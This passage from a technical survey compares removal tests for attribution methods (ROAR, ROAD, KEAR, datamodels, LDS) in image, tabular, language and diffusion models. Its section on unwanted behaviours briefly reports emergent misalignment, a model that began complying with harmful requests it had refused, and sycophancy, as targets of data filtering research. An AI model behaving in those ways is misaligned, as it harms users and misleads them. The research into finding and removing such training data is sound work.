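Here $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after deletion. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is what the surviving pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known, and only this term should count. In the example it is 0 bits. The second term is 1 bit, because the mask reveals the class completely. The last term is what the mask would still reveal about the class once the altered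 picture is known. It is 0 bits because the grey patch makes the mask visible in the picture, so it doesn't cancel the 1 bit from the mask. If the filling were indistinguishable from the background, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With masks from the most revealing attribution method, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full pictures.

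To make the filling less conspicuous, they replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together. They then add a little noise to keep the classifier from detecting the averaging.

The new filling changed how the methods ranked. With the old constant filling, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last among four versions of integrated gradients when the most important pixels were deleted first, and best when the least important were deleted first. With the new filling, it ranked best in both orders. The squared and VarGrad versions, the kind that had done best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, now ranked below plain integrated gradients. Across eight attribution methods, the rank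 correlation between the results of the two deletion orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

With the new filling, retraining also had little effect on how the attribution methods ranked. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and at 0.94 when the least important were removed first, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the resulting test ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

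ROAD also has the advantage of testing the original model. But the evidence for it is mostly that its results agree with one another, and two tests can agree because they share a bias. Park and colleagues note that it works only for images, because it needs neighbouring pixels to average. They describe another way to stop the leak, Eval-X, which measures accuracy with a model trained on images that have half their pixels missing at random. Because the gaps are random, that model can't learn anything about the class from them.

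### Blurring the map improves the score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) reports a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. The paper starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without using the model or the image therefore cannot add information about the model to the map, so it should be hard to raise the map's score this way on a test of how well it reflects the model.

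Song and colleagues compared maps before and after blurring, across three datasets, nine maps and three deletion levels. Blurring improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the mean ROAD score in 78. Max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby, did almost as well.

They also prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and still score better in ROAR. For example, a picture might have two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, with the first pixel's value as its label. The map ranks highest whichever pixel the model relies on, which is equally likely to be either. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixel, so the label survives half the time. Processing the map so that the first pixel always ranks highest makes it the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. But ROAR now always deletes the pixel that determines the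 label, so the map's score improves.

I think the inequality alone doesn't rule out real improvements. Removing noise from a photograph also adds no information about the scene, but it can make the photograph more accurate. Some of the 76 improvements could likewise be real improvements to a noisy map. Many may be small, since the count doesn't measure their size.

A simpler experiment in the same paper leaves less room for other explanations. Song and colleagues deleted half of each picture in CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, without using a model to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 70.99% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. At 90% deletion, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. The classifier can recover the information in a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but a compact hole removes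 the neighbours too.

The shape of the mask therefore has a large effect on the score, whether or not the ranking is right. The maps' smoothness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and deletion level. This probably explains part of the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which delete whole objects. Scattered random pixels are too weak a control for these two methods. Random patches about as compact as those the map selects would be a fairer control, though Song and colleagues recommend only that testers report the smoothness next to the score.

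### Negative scores

Negative attribution scores can make a good ranking look bad, which is the opposite of what compact masks do. ROAR is built on the expectation that deleting the most important features leaves almost no information about the label. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) say they think this is unrealistic, because a model may have failed to learn some useful features or may ignore duplicates of others, and these remain as residual information. However, they mainly blame the sign of the attribution scores.

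The long stroke of a handwritten 7 also occurs in a 1 and is better evidence for a 1, so an attribution for the class 7 may give it a negative score. Cai and colleagues use the term "secondary evidence" for features that a class shares with another class and that are better evidence for the other class. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring features first, so the stroke is among the last things left in a picture of a 7. In a picture of a 1, the same stroke has a high positive score and is deleted early. After deletion, the stroke appears only in the 7s and so identifies them with certainty, although in the original pictures it could belong to either digit.

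Their Theorem 1 generalizes this: secondary evidence carries more information about the class after deletion than before. The mechanism is convincing when two classes often share a feature. For example, if there are equal numbers of 0s, 1s and 7s, and the stroke appears in every 1 and in 90% of the 7s, deletion increases the information that the stroke gives about whether a picture is a 7 from 0.13 to 0.72 bits.

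As stated, though, the theorem is too broad. If only one 7 in a hundred has the stroke, its presence before deletion is strong evidence against a 7 and provides 0.23 bits. After deletion, the stroke is missing from almost every picture and provides about 0.005 bits. The proof fails in this case because it uses a first-order approximation, which is accurate only when deletion removes the shared feature from a small fraction of the pictures.

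Cai and colleagues show that negative scores on an object's own pixels are not necessarily a fault in the attribution. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which converts a raw score for each class into probabilities that sum to one. A patch of fur that raises the raw score for "dog" by 1 and for "wolf" by 2 can therefore lower the probability of "dog".

Hooker and colleagues' own results fit this account. On Food101, a classifier reached 80.87% accuracy when trained on only the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients scored lowest, 82.35% when trained on the highest-scoring 10%, and about 68% when trained on a random 10%. Pixels at both ends of the ranking appear to carry more information than those in the middle, where the scores are near zero. However, mask leakage could produce the same pattern, since the pixels at either end may trace the outline of the food.

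### Keeping the top features instead

The most direct fix is to rank features by the magnitude of their scores, so that those with large negative scores are also deleted early. Cai and colleagues write this as |ROAR|. Duplicate features that the model ignores remain a problem.

Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test. In KEAR (Keep and Retrain), the tester keeps the top-ranked features, deletes the rest and retrains the model. A good ranking now gives high accuracy, and information in the lower-ranked features doesn't distort the result because the tester has deleted them. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and judged it poor at telling ranking methods apart, since the methods' scores fell within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues reply that Hooker's comparison mixed signed rankings with unsigned ones such as squared SmoothGrad. ROAR gives those two groups very different scores, so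 mixing them made ROAR look better at telling methods apart than it was.

Cai and colleagues ran both tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (somewhat larger photographs), with a different network for each. They kept 10% of the pixels and averaged over five retrainings. The accuracies are in percent; lower is better for ROAR, higher for KEAR:

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
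|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, KEAR | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL10, KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

Under ROAR, every method does worse than random order, as Hooker and colleagues also found. Under KEAR, every method does better than random order, although the lead for gradients on STL10 is smaller than the spread between retrainings. The ranking of the methods also changes. On MNIST, integrated gradients rank last under ROAR and first under KEAR. On CIFAR-10, they only tie with SmoothGrad, given the spread.

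Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Cai and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the original model on the altered pictures. The version that needs the least compute, KAFT-C, fine-tunes only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. This also partly answers the objection that retraining tests a different model, because all the other layers stay frozen as they were in the model the attribution explained. Those layers cannot adapt to use features that they didn't use before.

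Cai and colleagues estimate a 100-fold speedup over KEAR from using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs (passes through the data). In their small experiments, they always fine-tuned the head for 10 epochs, while full training took 30 on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL10, so the same arithmetic gives speedups of 30-fold, 80-fold and 300-fold.

KAFT-C made a test on ImageNet practical, using two pretrained networks. Integrated gradients did well on a ResNet-50. With half the pixels deleted, fine-tuning recovered an accuracy of 50.13%, compared with 38.11% when pixels were deleted in random order. On SwinT, a transformer, integrated gradients did only slightly better than random order. With 90% of the pixels deleted, accuracy was 9.92% against 8.01% for random order, while a version of integrated gradients that adds noise along the path reached 42.92%.

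Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The gradients may be almost flat along most of the path from the baseline to the picture, so that adding them up gains little. Or features may cancel each other out. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the two inputs are equal at every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both gradients are therefore zero along the whole path, and both features score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off the diagonal, where the gradients are not zero and the features' effect can be detected.

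### Theory as the standard

Cai and colleagues judge KEAR right and ROAR wrong largely because KEAR's results match theory. They expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients, and they treat ROAR's failure to reproduce this order as a distortion. But a removal test is meant to check whether attribution methods work as theory predicts, so a test chosen because its results match the theory cannot be evidence for that theory.

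They also apply the standard inconsistently. When integrated gradients fail on SwinT, they trust the test and look for the fault in the method. I think they are right to do so, but someone who judged the test by theory would have had to conclude that KAFT-C is distorted on transformers.

KEAR might also favour integrated gradients even if they were no more faithful, partly because of the circularity described in the first section. Integrated gradients measure each pixel against a baseline picture, and the test deletes pixels by setting them to the same baseline. Cai and colleagues count this as a theoretical strength of the method, but Covert and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits suggests that it may instead give the method an advantage in the test.

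Mask leakage is another problem. A mask that reveals the class can raise accuracy, which makes a ranking look worse in ROAR but better in KEAR, where high accuracy is the goal. Cai and colleagues fill removed features with a constant and reject ROAD's filling, arguing that a filling unrelated to the attribution's baseline introduces its own bias. Freezing most of the network should limit the leakage, since the frozen layers were never trained to use masks, but it may not eliminate it.

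Even with the sign issue corrected, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did worse than random order on the ImageNet ResNet-50. With half the pixels deleted, they scored 32.43% and 31.85% under KAFT-C, compared with 38.11% for random order. The sign issue therefore cannot fully explain why these methods did badly in ROAR.

The case against using ROAR on signed scores still holds, because it depends on the mechanism and not on the theory. Showing that KEAR ranks methods correctly would require models whose reliance on each feature is known in advance.

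### Columns that stand in for each other

Redundancy is easier to see in tables with a dozen or so columns than in photographs. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) trained one neural network to predict house prices in Bangalore and another to predict invariant mass from electron collisions at CERN. They ranked the features with integrated gradients and with Kernel SHAP, an estimator of Shapley values, and ran ROAR on both datasets. The error rose almost linearly as they deleted features, from none to all of them. Deleting the top-ranked features increased the error about as much as deleting lower-ranked ones.

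Hama and colleagues offer two possible explanations: neither method can find the important features for this task, or most features can be replaced by combinations of others. The second is much more plausible for the collision data, because only 8 of the 16 features are independent and the rest can be calculated from them. The rankings also did well when Hama and colleagues deleted features without retraining the model. On the collision data, Kernel SHAP scored 16.8 and integrated gradients scored 16.3, while a random order should score about zero. The methods therefore pass a test of which features the model uses, even though they look useless after retraining, which tests what information the data contain.

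They also found that ranking features by signed score did almost as well in ROAR as ranking them by magnitude. They had expected magnitude to do clearly better, because a feature that strongly lowers a prediction matters as much to the error as one that raises it. But when the remaining columns can replace whatever the tester deletes, correcting for the sign makes little difference.

In *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, Salih (2025) deleted one column at a time, always the one ranked highest by SHAP, and refitted a linear or logistic model. On survey data about diabetes, deleting the top column, general health, lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) only from 0.7318 to 0.7221. On simulated data with correlated columns, the score stayed at 0.7899 through two deletions.

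The clearest case is a dataset on wine quality. Deleting alcohol content lowered the share of variance explained from 0.292 to 0.264, and then deleting density lowered it to 0.145. When alcohol was deleted, the model could still use density in its place, so the much smaller first drop doesn't show that alcohol is less important than density. Salih trained and tested on the same rows and had no random-removal control, so the exact sizes of these drops deserve little weight.

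Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, ran a stronger test and got a better result for SHAP. They used boosted decision trees with 13 features to predict whether students would answer the next exercise correctly, on two datasets from the same tutoring system. They ranked the features on one group of students and measured the AUC on another. They also deleted the same columns for every student, so every row had the same gaps, which rules out mask leakage.

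On the larger dataset, the AUC fell from 0.777 with all features to 0.647 without the five that SHAP ranked highest, compared with an average of 0.750 without five random ones. The SHAP ranking beat the random average at every size tested on both datasets. But ranking features by shuffling them, or by how much each one helps the trees split the data, worked about as well. The results support the claim that the top features matter, but give no particular reason to prefer SHAP.

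Even here, correlated features hid some of the importance. Padi and colleagues also deleted features by theme. Removing the two features on difficulty lowered the model's score by 0.056, the four on earlier performance by 0.044 and the two on response time by 0.007, which adds up to 0.107 for eight features. Removing the top five features together, all of which belong to these three themes, lowered it by 0.130. When they deleted one theme at a time, the other themes made up for part of the loss.

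## Deleting the training samples ranked most important

Deleting training samples instead of features tests the claim that a model makes a certain prediction because particular samples were in its training set. Training data attribution is a claim about what a retrained model would do, so the objection to ROAR that the retrained model is not the one being explained is weaker here. The test samples also stay intact, so there is no mask leakage. The main difficulty is the compute required, since every deletion needs its own training run.

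### Leaving out one sample

The most direct measure of a sample's effect is leave-one-out retraining. The tester trains one model on all the samples and another on all but one, then compares their losses on a test sample. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text. They left out 50 randomly chosen passages one at a time and repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out training noise, which took 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 232,585 passages in the corpus would take more than 11 million runs.

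Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from classical statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect from one trained model. In the version that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give, sample $z_i$ receives a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)\Big]$$

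Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss and $N$ for the number of training samples. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training, and with $\varepsilon = -1/N$ the sample drops out. As $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero, the best parameters shift at the rate $-H^{-1}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_i$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by the test sample's gradient and by $-1/N$ gives the estimated effect of deletion:

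$$L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

A sample gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the test loss. The Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, because the other samples only weakly constrain the parameters there.

The estimate uses the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ to predict the effect of a full deletion. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is unrealistic for large networks. Another problem is the size of the Hessian, which would have about 15 quadrillion entries for GPT2-small. Later methods therefore add further approximations. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix for each layer, while TRAK and LoGRA use random projections to shorten the gradients. LoRIF compresses the shortened gradients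 again, which made attribution feasible for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues used their 2,550 runs to check two of these methods. For each of 487 test passages, they compared the predicted effects of the 50 deletions with the measured ones. The mean rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means the method orders about 63% of pairs of samples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some training noise probably remains in the measured effects, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect method.

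### Leaving out the top k

One deletion rarely changes a prediction, so most testers delete a group. The top-k removal test, which some researchers call a brittleness test, goes as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data and choose a query, a test sample that the model classifies correctly.
2. Score every training sample for its effect on this query, and rank them.
3. Delete the k samples at the top.
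4. Train new models from scratch on the rest, with several random seeds.
5. Average the new models' margins on the query, meaning the raw score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the average is below zero, the prediction has flipped.
6. Repeat with other queries, other values of k, and k samples chosen at random.

The fourth step matters most for queries near the border between two classes, whose predicted class can change from one random seed to the next even when no samples are deleted.

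*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* runs the test with 100 queries each on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, another image dataset, and 50 on RTE, a language dataset. The paper's own methods flipped the most queries on Fashion-MNIST. TRAK was nearly level with them on CIFAR-10, and an EK-FAC influence function led for small deletions on RTE. Once a query flips, the tester stops testing it and counts it as flipped for every larger k. This saves training runs, but a flip caused by an unlucky seed stays in the count.

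### TREX

*TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) adapts ROAR, a feature-removal test, to check which training rows matter to boosted decision trees. Influence functions need gradients, which trees lack because they divide the data with abrupt splits, so TREX fits a second, smoother model that imitates the trees. This model treats two rows as similar if the trees send them to the same leaves, and its prediction is a weighted sum over the training rows. Each row's term in that sum is its score.

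The researchers used four datasets of between 7,043 and 299,285 rows each. The datasets covered customer retention, requests for employee access, personal income and a population survey. For each dataset, they ranked the training rows by their combined effect on 50 random test rows, deleted them in steps of 10% up to 90%, and retrained after each step. They repeated this 20 times.

Accuracy stayed "relatively high" even after Brophy and Lowd deleted a random 90% of the training rows. Deleting rows in TREX's order generally made accuracy fall earliest and furthest. They could not include the existing influence method for boosted trees because it was too slow. It needed 29,900 seconds for a single test row of the largest dataset, so 50 test rows would have taken 17 days.

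Random deletion does little harm partly because the training data is redundant, but accuracy may also be an insensitive measure here. On the access requests, boosted trees reached 94.7% with all the data, while four simpler models reached between 93.9% and 94.1%. Scores this close suggest that most rows share one label, in which case a model could learn very little and still score over 90%.

### How few samples a prediction needs

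If deleting the samples that one ranking puts first doesn't flip a prediction, deleting those that another ranking puts first still might. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, therefore looked for the smallest set of training images whose deletion makes retrained classifiers misclassify a given test image on average. They call this set the image's data support.

"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" looks for the smallest set of training images whose removal flips a classifier's prediction on one test image. Trying every subset is impossible, so the paper uses a datamodel, a linear function that predicts the margin on that test image from which training images are present. The datamodel is fitted to the results of 300,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. For k = 10, 20, 40 and so on, the paper deletes the k images with the largest weights,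 retrains and records the margin. It then interpolates to estimate the k at which the margin reaches zero, and adds 20% to that number to be safe.

For about half of 300 random test images, the estimated support was at most 250 of the 50,000 training images. The prediction flipped for more than a quarter of the test images after deleting fewer than 100 training images, and for a fifth after deleting fewer than 40. Ilyas and colleagues trained several more classifiers without the estimated support and confirmed the flip for over 90% of the test images. The estimates are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller sets.

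The other rankings, based on influence functions, gradients and image similarity, did much worse in the same search. The best of them needed more than 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the test images. A tester who had only those rankings would have concluded that the predictions were far more robust than they are.

The datamodels also predicted how much the margin would change. Across deletions of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in five ways, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.96.

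### Language models

A language model's answer has no margin to cross, so testers usually measure perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ALinFiK*, trained Llama3.2-1B on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and then retrained it five times without the tenth of the data that each method ranked highest. These are the average perplexities:

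| Deleted tenth | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 19.660 |
| Random | 19.679 |
| BM25 (word overlap) | 19.681 |
| LoGRA | 19.708 |
| RapidIn | 19.715 |
| ALinFiK | 19.717 |

All the changes are tiny, with the largest at 0.3%, and random deletion alone produces a third of that. The three methods that use gradients differ clearly from the other two, but ALinFiK leads RapidIn by only 0.001, and we can't tell from an average over five runs whether that gap is more than training noise. ALinFiK's practical advantage is speed. It uses a small network to predict gradient-based scores and took five minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for RapidIn.

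Li and colleagues got much larger changes with GPT2-small. They chose ten test passages, deleted the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked training passages separately for each one, retrained with three seeds and measured perplexity on that passage alone. This is the average change for LoRIF's ranking:

| Training passages deleted | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
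| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

One likely reason for the contrast with ALinFiK is that each deletion here targets a single passage, while ALinFiK's scores are averages over a set of test samples, and few training samples matter to every test sample in the set.

Li and colleagues warn that a smaller training set also means fewer training steps, which could raise perplexity by itself. They had no random-removal control, but deleting the lowest-ranked passages partly serves as one. It removed as many passages and training steps as deleting the highest-ranked ones, yet perplexity fell. The rise in the middle column must therefore come from which passages were missing. The test gives much weaker evidence about which method is better. LoRIF's lead over LoGRA on the highest-ranked passages was clear only at 25%, where it was 0.40,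 with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.86.

The test can also target a single fact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, adds false claims to the training data, such as that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. It then deletes ten samples per entity and retrains the model. The retrained models repeated the false claims less often when the deleted samples were selected using attribution methods than when they were selected using simpler baselines.

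### Unwanted behaviours

Developers would like to use attribution to find the training data that causes an unwanted behaviour and delete it. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests this by comparing it with deleting random samples. It covers the main kinds of attribution, including language models that rate each document, probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) and EK-FAC. For most behaviours, none of them worked better than random deletion.

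One of the behaviours was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contain both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet deleting 10% of the documents, chosen by any of the methods, did not make the model say it less.

The post also reports that the methods did work on a test mixture in which some of the data caused emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports success at filtering out such data. Its method scores each sample by its effect on an internal direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". A model trained on a full dataset of insecure code had an "evil" score of about 1%, while one trained on only the top-ranked samples scored around 10%.

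Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes reducing a behaviour that nobody had planted. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The method measures how this training changed the model's internal activations, then ranks the answer pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matches that change. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and retraining eliminated 63% of the behaviour, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In that paper's own test, the same method did not reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, even after 60,000 pairs were deleted.

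The paper concludes that sycophancy is spread thinly across the data rather than concentrated in a few samples. But the deletion result could also mean that the ranking was wrong. The post on data filtering provides separate evidence for the first explanation. It reports that training on a narrow subset, such as coding problems alone, reproduces most general assistant-like behaviours. If almost any part of the data can teach a behaviour, deleting a tenth of it will not remove the behaviour, even if the ranking is accurate.

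Luo and colleagues found a way to distinguish a bad ranking from a weak intervention. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Abstention is desirable, but the problem is the same. They fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters, ranked the fine-tuning samples with influence functions, and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They deleted these samples or doubled their weight, retrained the models, and compared the results with those from doing the same to random sets of equal size. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

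They then kept the same samples but rewrote their answers as either abstentions or replies. Abstention rose or fell as intended, and by much more than when they rewrote random samples. The ranking had therefore found samples that could influence the behaviour, although deleting them had shown almost no effect. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar difference with images. Mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the predictions for half of the test images, because a wrong label is a stronger signal than a missing image.

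This means the ranking is still useful to a developer who is willing to rewrite data. But the usual claim about influence functions is that they predict the effect of changing the weight of the original samples, and the deletions are still direct evidence against that.

### Dataset size and class balance

Deleting samples usually makes a model worse simply because it has less data to train on. Testers can control for this by comparing the result with random removal of the same number of samples. A variant listed in DFKI's catalogue instead keeps the dataset at full size. The tester leaves the top-ranked samples unchanged, randomly flips the labels of all the others and retrains. If the explanation is complete, the prediction should stay the same. The drawback is that the training set then consists mostly of noise.

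Class balance is harder to control. If a method picks only samples from the query's own class, deleting them makes that class rarer and pushes the retrained model towards the other classes. Random removal doesn't reveal this problem because it takes samples from all classes and roughly preserves their balance.

The effect of class imbalance depends on how many images the tester deletes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the classifier's probabilities follow the class frequencies, deleting 250 images from one class multiplies its odds against any other class by 0.95. That flips a prediction only if the class was ahead by less than about 51.3% to 48.7%. Ilyas and colleagues' classifiers were about 90% accurate even when trained on half the data, so class imbalance alone cannot explain why predictions flipped for half of the test images in their experiment.

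The worry is more serious for TREX. Deleting rows in ranked order can remove a whole class long before the tester has deleted 90% of a two-class table, as deleting the rows with a = 1 did in the small table of the first section. If most of the 50 test rows belong to the larger class, the training rows that support them probably do too, and deleting those first would make accuracy collapse regardless of how well the method ranked them within the class.

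Attribution rankings do produce class-imbalanced selections. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* also reverses the removal test by training on only the top-ranked 1% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 30.8% with 500 random images, but 15.7% with the 500 that TRAK ranked highest for a set of queries. Taking equal numbers from each class substantially improved TRAK and the other existing methods, so class imbalance caused much of the deficit.

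The removal test in the same paper deletes only samples that share the query's label, so its random baseline deletes the same number of samples from the same class. Deleting from one class may still inflate the number of flips, as the paper acknowledges, but this would affect every method. Because of the restriction, the test compares only how methods rank samples within a class and doesn't measure whether they find influential samples in other classes.

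### Similar samples and generated images

Matching for class does not control for similarity. A method could do well on the test without using the model at all, just by choosing the training samples that look most like the query. The clearest measurements of how well this works come from diffusion models that generate images.

A generated image has no correct label that could flip, so *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) compares images generated from the same random starting noise before and after deletion. When a random 40% of the training images are deleted and the model is retrained from scratch, the same noise still produces a very similar image. A larger change after deleting the top-ranked images is therefore evidence that the generated image depended on them.

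Their leave-k-out test starts with 20 generated pictures. For each picture, they select the top-ranked 2% of the training images. They delete all the selected images together, up to 40% of the data, retrain once and generate the 20 pictures again from the same noise. As a control, they repeat the procedure with randomly selected images. Deleting for all 20 pictures at once saves 19 training runs, but the model that regenerates each picture also lacks the images selected for the other 19.

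The score is an AUC, which here is the chance that a picture changes more after targeted deletion than after random deletion. A score of 0.5 means targeted deletion does no better than random. Each score in the table is an average over four measures of image similarity, from 120 pictures per dataset. ArtBench10 contains artworks, and COCO contains captioned photographs.

| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
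|---|---|---|---|
| Same class (for COCO, similar caption) | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| DINO image similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DAS, an influence method | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

MUCS, Serrà and colleagues' own method, makes a copy of the model unlearn the generated picture, then checks which training images the copy handles worse than the original.

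Choosing images of the same class was only slightly better than choosing at random, so class explains little of the success of DAS and MUCS on the first two datasets. Choosing similar images worked better, so similarity explains more, but DAS and MUCS still did much better on these datasets. On COCO, DAS only matched DINO and CLIP, two general-purpose image networks that use no information from the diffusion model.

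That tie removes the reason to believe that DAS gets information from the diffusion model beyond what is in the pictures themselves. To support that claim, DAS would have to beat a similarity ranking, because beating random removal is too easy. The deletions on COCO can still be meaningful, since pictures may really depend on the training images that resemble them, in which case a similarity ranking is right to put those images first.

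The scores also depend on how the change in the pictures is measured. When Serrà and colleagues used CLIP to measure how much the COCO pictures had changed, the CLIP and DINO rankings scored 0.764 and 0.766, ahead of MUCS at 0.715. The CLIP ranking's score is circular because the same network was used to select the images and measure the result. Combining MUCS with the class or caption, DINO and CLIP rankings raised its average on COCO from 0.757 to 0.801, which suggests that the similarity rankings included influential images that MUCS had missed. On CIFAR-10, the same combination lowered the average from 0.897 to 0.713.

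## Deleting random subsets and checking the predicted change

Testers delete many random subsets of features or samples. For each subset, they add up the scores of the deleted items to predict the change, then measure the actual change. The correlation between predicted and actual changes across subsets tests the sizes of the scores, since a score of 0.4 should mean twice the effect of a score of 0.2. Deleting only the top-ranked items uses just the order of the scores and reveals little about the lower ones.

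### Features

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the version for features, known as faithfulness correlation:

$$\mu = \underset{S:\,|S|=k}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to b})\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $S$ is a set of $k$ features, and $x_{S\to b}$ is the input with those features set to their baseline values.

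Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a certain chance of approval. Resetting income, debt, savings and age to their means lowers that chance by 50, 20, 10 and 0 percentage points, and the effects add up when the tester resets several columns. Explanation A has exactly these scores. Explanation B has 27, 26, 25 and 2. With $k = 2$ there are six subsets:

| Columns reset | Measured drop | Predicted by A | Predicted by B |
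|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | 70 | 70 | 53 |
| Income, savings | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Income, age | 50 | 50 | 29 |
| Debt, savings | 30 | 30 | 51 |
| Debt, age | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Savings, age | 10 | 10 | 27 |

The correlation is 1.00 for A and 0.67 for B. A deletion curve could not distinguish them, because both rank the columns in the same order.

However, the correlation doesn't detect an error that is the same in every score. Because every subset has the same size, adding 10 points to every score raises all the predictions equally and leaves the correlation at 1.00. Age would then get a score of 10 points, although the model ignores it.

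With more features, the tester can try only a sample of the subsets, because there are over 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 features out of 100. Bhatt and colleagues draw subsets at random and concede that the estimate may be inaccurate. The tester must also choose a baseline value and run the model on partly deleted inputs, so distribution shift affects this test as much as it affects deletion curves.

### Training samples

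The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, applies the same idea to training data attribution. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it with this procedure:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training samples.
2. Train five models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on a query. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct class.
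3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the samples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 100 averaged outputs and the 100 sums.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 queries, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

In symbols, for a query $z$ and scores $\tau_i(z)$,

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)\big\}_{j}\Big)$$

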